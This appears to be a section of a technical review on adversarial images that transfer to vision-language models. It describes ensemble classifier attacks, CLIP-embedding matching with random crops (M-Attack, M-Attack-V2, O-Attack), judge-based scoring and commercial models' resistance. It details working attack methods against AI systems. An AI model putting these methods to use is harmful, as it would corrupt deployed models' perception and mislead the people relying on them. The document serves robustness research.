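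### Making a model report a chosen object

A targeted attack better tests whether more than distortion transfers, since general damage to a picture of a dog is unlikely to make a model describe a ship. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made targeted images using up to 64 ImageNet classifiers at once, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They asked three openly available vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision, to describe the images. GPT-4 judged whether each description mentioned the target object (a cat, car, ship, deer or bird). The attack counted as a failure if GPT-4 judged the image highly corrupted.

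Success on classifiers rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of surrogates T:

$$\text{ASR} = a \log T + C$$

Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on the vision-language models, but with lower success rates for every chosen object. Success also varied widely between models and objects. Phi-3-vision was the most resistant, although it was the smallest of the three models.

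The logarithmic rule is empirical and cannot hold indefinitely, because success cannot exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a large number of surrogates T, the loss on a typical target exceeds the lowest possible value by about d/(2T), where d is the number of pixel values. With 64 surrogates and a 224-by-224 colour image, this excess would be about 1,200, but the losses they measured were at most about 10. The theorem therefore does not explain why success improves at these ensemble sizes.

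How the attacker combines the surrogates also matters. With MI-FGSM, the gradients of many models increasingly cancelled each other out, and the attack made less progress. Liu and colleagues instead used a method that favours flat regions where the surrogates' optima lie close together, and computed gradients on copies of the image with randomly altered frequencies. Without the frequency changes, the attack's success rate at making the classifier Swin-v2 predict "car" fell from 65% to 44%. They did not repeat this comparison on the vision-language models, so it is unclear how much the frequency changes helped there.

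### The role of the image encoder

The closest evidence for question answering comes from adversarial images made on vision-language models rather than on classifiers. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested versions of LLaVA that shared a language model but had different image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into vectors. In both captioning and question answering, untargeted adversarial images transferred well between encoders of the same family but poorly between families, and the shared language model made little difference.

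Classifier-made images may lose strength partly because an ImageNet classifier is a poor stand-in for the target model's encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a perturbation must first change the encoder's output, and that this change must then survive the rest of the model and alter the text. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP encoders, which learn from pictures and captions, and reports an average targeted success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6.

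## Attacks built on image encoders, and the role of sampling in them

An attack on a classifier raises a loss that depends on a fixed list of classes, but a vision-language model has no such list because it can answer in any words. Its image encoder turns a picture into vectors, a connecting network converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Many vision-language models have encoders similar to CLIP, which is freely available. Most recent attacks therefore alter a picture until CLIP-like encoders represent it much as they represent a different picture, without using the language model.

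### Similarity between vectors

Let f be the surrogate encoder and $x_{tar}$ a picture of what the attacker wants the target model to describe. In general form, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} S(x'), \qquad S(x') = \cos\left(f(x'),\, f(x_{tar})\right)$$

An untargeted version pushes f(x′) away from the vector of the original photograph instead.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared matching an image to a target picture with matching it to a target sentence. With a CLIP encoder, pictures generated from the sentence had a similarity of 0.313 to it. Adversarial images made by matching such a picture reached 0.302, and those made by matching the sentence reached 0.570. The sentence-matched images probably exploit a quirk of the surrogate, since they scored far higher than pictures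 that actually show the scene. Later attacks mostly match pictures. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, credit the 2023 study, whose attack they call AttackVLM, with showing that matching pictures works better.

Under this objective, loss height becomes the similarity S, which cannot exceed 1, and flatness becomes how little S changes near the image. The two are linked near the top. The slope of S with respect to the encoder's vector u has length

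$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - S^2}}{\|u\|}$$

so it shrinks towards zero as S approaches 1. Close to that maximum, a small change p in the pixels turns the vector by some angle θ and lowers S by about θ²/2. An image there has flat surroundings if the encoder's output hardly turns when the pixels change.

### The common-weakness attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, joined flatness to the use of several surrogates. They developed the method on classifiers and then applied it to Google's chatbot Bard. Let $p_i$ be the peak of model i's loss nearest to the adversarial image, and $H_i$ the curvature there, with its sign chosen so that a peak counts as positive. The image's average shortfall from these peaks is half the left-hand side of

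$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[(x'-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x'-p_i)\right] \leq \mathbb{E}_i\left[\|H_i\|_F\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}_i\left[\|x'-p_i\|_2^2\right]$$

The first factor on the right measures how sharp the peaks are, and the second measures how far they lie from the image. Chen and colleagues call a point where both factors are small a common weakness of the models. This resembles the three-hills example, where a hill's width corresponds to curvature and its shift to distance.

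The inequality assumes that sharpness and distance are unrelated. If half the models have a curvature of 1 and a squared distance of 1, and the other half have 9 for both, the left side is 41 and the right side is only 25, so the inequality fails.

To find flat regions, the attack takes one signed step downhill and computes the next gradient there, much like RAP with a single inner step. To bring the peaks together, it then visits the surrogates in turn, with a small step uphill on each. Suppose there are two surrogates with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the small step is β. The second gradient comes from a point already shifted along the first, so it is about $g_2 + \beta H_2 g_1$, where H now stands for the ordinary Hessian. Averaged over both orders, the total is

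$$g_1 + g_2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

The extra term moves the image to where the surrogates' gradients agree. The attack thus samples downhill for flatness and uphill for agreement.

Its successor, SSA-CWA, added random changes to the image's frequencies and succeeded on 22% of images against Bard. It has done poorly against later models. In tests by Li and colleagues, it succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 95% for their own method, M-Attack. It also took about 25 times as long per image as M-Attack. The difference in success rates is weak evidence against flatness, because the two attacks used different surrogates.

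### Random crops

M-Attack adds cropping to the similarity objective. At each of 300 steps it does the following:

1. Cut a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the adversarial image, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Do the same with the target picture.
3. Compute the similarity between the two crops on three CLIP encoders and average it.
4. Move the pixels one signed step in the direction that raises the average.

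Cropping is another form of sampling by random transformation. The attack optimizes the average similarity over crops, estimating the gradient from a single crop at each step. The gradient is zero for pixels outside the crop, which concentrates the changes in the middle of the image. A square crop covering three quarters of the area always includes the centre, but it includes a pixel 5% of the way in from two adjacent edges only about 14% of the time.

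Li and colleagues found that matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on the target models. This is the same overfitting that I-FGSM shows on classifiers. Their other tests suggest that shifting the part of the image that the encoder sees is important, since random rotation and translation also worked fairly well, whereas random colour changes did not. Crops of 10% to 40% of the area cut success on GPT-4o from 95% to 57%, probably because they contain too little of the picture.

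### Crops compared with pixel noise

Averaging gradients over crops, like averaging them over pixel noise, gives an unbiased estimate of the averaged objective's gradient but a biased estimate of the gradient for the image itself. With crops, the averaged objective is highest for an image whose parts all resemble the target picture. This bias lowered the whole-image similarity that Li and colleagues measured on the surrogate, but the images transferred better.

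Crops give much noisier gradients. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients from two crops of the same image while keeping the target crop fixed. Their cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the crops shared less than 80% of their combined area. In M-Attack, where the target crop also changes, the similarity between gradients from successive steps was close to zero.

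Zhao and colleagues attribute much of this to the fixed grid of patches in vision transformers. Shifting the picture by 4 pixels moves 29% of the pixels in a 14-pixel-wide patch into the next patch, and 13% of those in a 32-pixel-wide patch. Pixel noise leaves every pixel in its patch, so noise with a modest radius should disturb the gradient less, although they did not measure this. ResNet-50, which has no such grid, gave consistent gradients when the crops overlapped widely.

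Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops at each step, usually ten. They bound the variance of the average by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar{\rho}\,\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of one crop's gradient and $\bar{\rho}$ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean. They interpret the second term as a useful direction that the crops share. But the shared direction is the mean, which the deviations exclude by definition. If the crops are drawn independently, their deviations have an average product of zero and the variance is exactly σ²/K, the same rule as for pixel noise.

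With ten crops, the similarity between successive steps rose from near zero to about 0.2. Averaging alone would produce this increase. If the random part of a single-crop gradient has 40 times the squared length of the part shared by all crops, two single-crop gradients have a similarity of 0.02, and two ten-crop averages have a similarity of 0.2.

The same ratio helps explain why M-Attack works with only one crop per step. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier for pixel noise, about 44% of its gradient signs would be wrong, compared with 31% for ten crops. With steps of one level, a pixel would still move in the right direction by 0.13 levels per step on average. Over 300 steps, that would add up to 38 levels, more than the budget of 16. Attacks on classifiers usually take only ten steps, so errors have far less chance to cancel.

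Each crop requires one gradient per surrogate, as a noisy copy does, but an attacker needs more crops for the same accuracy. M-Attack computes 900 gradients per image, M-Attack-V2 computes 12,000, and GGS computes 200. Zhao and colleagues report that their method takes 9% longer than M-Attack, but they timed it with two crops rather than ten. Nie and colleagues measured about 283 seconds per image with ten crops.

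### Sampling with the encoders fixed

Besides using more crops per step, M-Attack-V2 adds a fourth CLIP encoder, momentum, and two extra target images that resemble the first. It transforms these extra images only mildly so that the target changes less between steps. In the ablation by Zhao and colleagues, going back to one crop per step while keeping the other changes lowered the success rate from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna.

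These results come from 100 image pairs and vary a good deal between experiments. With the same settings, the full attack scored 58% on GPT-6 Luna in one test and 76% in another, a larger difference than removing the extra crops made. The benefit of extra crops is more credible because it also appeared when Zhao and colleagues varied the number of crops. Increasing the number from five to forty raised success from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol, but there was no consistent trend on GPT-6 Luna.

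They also varied the surrogates. MPCAttack, a rival method, uses three CLIP encoders, an encoder called DINOv2 and a small vision-language model.

| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | 40% | 40% | 24% | 85% |
| MPCAttack | Its own five | 48% | 38% | 49% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP encoders | 60% | 61% | 76% | 97% |
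| M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack's five | 74% | 62% | 81% | 98% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIP encoders and two others | 73% | 75% | 83% | 99% |

Switching the method to M-Attack-V2 while keeping MPCAttack's surrogates raises results on the GPT-6 models by 24 to 32 points. Giving M-Attack-V2 two more surrogates of other kinds raises them by 7 to 14 points. In this comparison, the way an attack uses its surrogates therefore matters more than the added surrogates, but the methods differ in more than their sampling.

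Nie and colleagues' O-Attack uses the same three encoders as M-Attack but roughly doubles its average success over six commercial models, from 39.7% to 81.4%. It matches vectors from several late layers instead of the last one, compares the image with captions as well as pictures, and uses ten crops. It also samples variants of the surrogate through dropout, which switches off random parts of the encoder at each step. The objective rewards high average similarity over surrogates and views, and penalises variance in that similarity.

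Removing dropout lowered average success to 71.2%, and using three crops instead of ten lowered it to 71.7%. Both effects may be smaller than they look. The reduced versions' success rates on individual models are all whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers tested them on 100 images, whereas the full attack's rates come from 1,000. Among the versions with whole percentages, three other dropout schedules averaged 72.7% to 75.8%, only 1.5 to 4.6 points above no dropout, and using eight crops instead of three added 5.6 points.

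There is no comparable test of flatness. Zhao and colleagues measured how much gradients vary between crops, but not how much the similarity varies under small changes to the finished images. O-Attack's variance penalty favours images that do well on all views, which resembles flatness, but Nie and colleagues did not test the attack with only the penalty removed.

### How much comes from the surrogate

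Using an image encoder as the surrogate is not enough to make an attack transfer. AttackVLM, which matches whole images on a single CLIP encoder, succeeded at most 5% of the time on the six commercial models that Zhao and colleagues tested. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) matches several reference pictures at several layers of a CLIP encoder. It succeeded at most 4% of the time when Zhao and colleagues ran its code, but this test may understate the method because the original reference pictures were unavailable.

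The choice of encoder nevertheless has a very large effect on some models. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with different pairs of surrogates:

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, patches 14 pixels wide | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| CLIP, patches 16 pixels wide | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| CLIP, patches 32 pixels wide | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| DINOv2, patches 14 pixels wide | 91% | 81% | 5% |

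Replacing one pair of CLIP encoders with another raised success on Claude 3.7 from 6% to 70%. Li and colleagues found that M-Attack also depends on the choice of encoders. Leaving out the encoder with 32-pixel patches cut success from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. These differences are far larger than the effect of averaging more crops.

Adversarial images made with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, succeeded against GPT-4o about as often as those made with CLIP. This suggests that an attack may not need a surrogate trained on captions. Resemblance to a caption-trained encoder cannot explain DINOv2's success, so the similarity objective and the crops must account for much of it.

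Encoders can also rely on different parts of a picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compared the 20% of patches that were most important to each of two models. For a CLIP encoder and SigLIP, another encoder trained on captions, the shared patches made up 10% to 16% of all those in the two sets, compared with 11% for two random selections. The attack therefore targets regions that match a caption of the picture. Its budget limits the average change across pixels, so these regions can change by more than ε. If half the budget is spread evenly and the other half goes to a fifth of the pixels, those pixels can change by 3ε. Success rates are then not comparable with those of attacks that limit every pixel to ε.

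The gain over images made with classifiers cannot be cleanly split between the surrogate and the sampling, because the effect of each depends on the other. Li and colleagues found that most attacks failed without cropping, and that using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40%. The evidence suggests that high success requires both suitable encoders and at least some cropping, and that averaging more crops per step adds another 5 to 15 points. Most of the earlier images made with classifiers also came from untargeted attacks, so their success rates are for an easier task.

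Running the same attack on a classifier would separate the two causes better. A classifier such as ResNet-50 also computes a vector just before its class scores, so an attacker could match crops on that vector with the same objective, number of steps and budget. The difference from CLIP would then come from the surrogate alone. Using GGS to guide pixel-level samples on a CLIP encoder would show whether it still beats random sampling when the objective changes.

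### How researchers score a misdescription

An image has no single correct description, so these studies rely on automated judges. Li and colleagues have the target model caption both the altered image and the target picture. A language model then rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counts as success. The judge's instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to captions with the same general theme but different descriptions, so an attack can count as successful when its caption is only loosely related to the target's.

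Success rates depend heavily on the threshold. On 1,000 images, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 86.8% of the time at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.8. The threshold can also change which of two attacks does better. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AnyAttack, which trains a network to produce the perturbations, succeeded more often than M-Attack at 0.3 (21.1% versus 19.4%) but less often at 0.5 (4.6% versus 5.5%). Zhao and colleagues kept the threshold of 0.3, while Nie and colleagues used 0.5, so their success rates are not comparable.

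Chance matches are rare under this scoring, since attacks that barely work score only a few percent. They are more common under a second measure, which checks the caption for keywords that people assigned to the target picture. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, AttackVLM scored 11% to 18% on the commercial models at the loosest setting of this second measure.

Small samples also inflate the measured success rates. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their main comparison on 1,000 image pairs instead of 100, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 60% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 61% on GPT-6 Luna. The ranking of the attacks hardly changed, and M-Attack-V2 still led M-Attack by 25 to 29 percentage points on these models.

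### Which commercial models resist

In 2025, M-Attack succeeded least often on Claude models, at 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A year later the order had reversed, with the same attack succeeding 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra. It also succeeded 95% of the time on Grok 4.7 and 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the results depend strongly on patch size, a change of encoder or image processing could explain the reversal, but the tests cannot confirm this because the companies' models are closed.

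Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on 24 models. It succeeded least often against Seed 2.0 (49.2%), followed by MiMo V2.5 (62.3%) and MiniMax M3 (64.6%). The adversarial images also disrupted question answering, although the attack does not use the questions. On six commercial models, average accuracy on questions about the original pictures fell from 60.7% to 16.1%.

More reasoning did not reliably protect against O-Attack, which succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 64% of attempts without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps little because it takes place in text, after the encoder has encoded the image incorrectly.

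Images meant to defeat a model's safety training have proved much harder to transfer than images that make a model describe them wrongly. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 study that Nie and colleagues cite, largely failed to find any that transferred.

Purification with a diffusion model still works against these attacks if it is strong enough. On GPT-4o, light purification left M-Attack with 43% success and M-Attack-V2 with 72%, so the newer attack's pattern seems to survive mild processing better. Strong purification cut the success rates to 4% and 7%, but it comes close to generating a new picture and may also remove details that the model needs.
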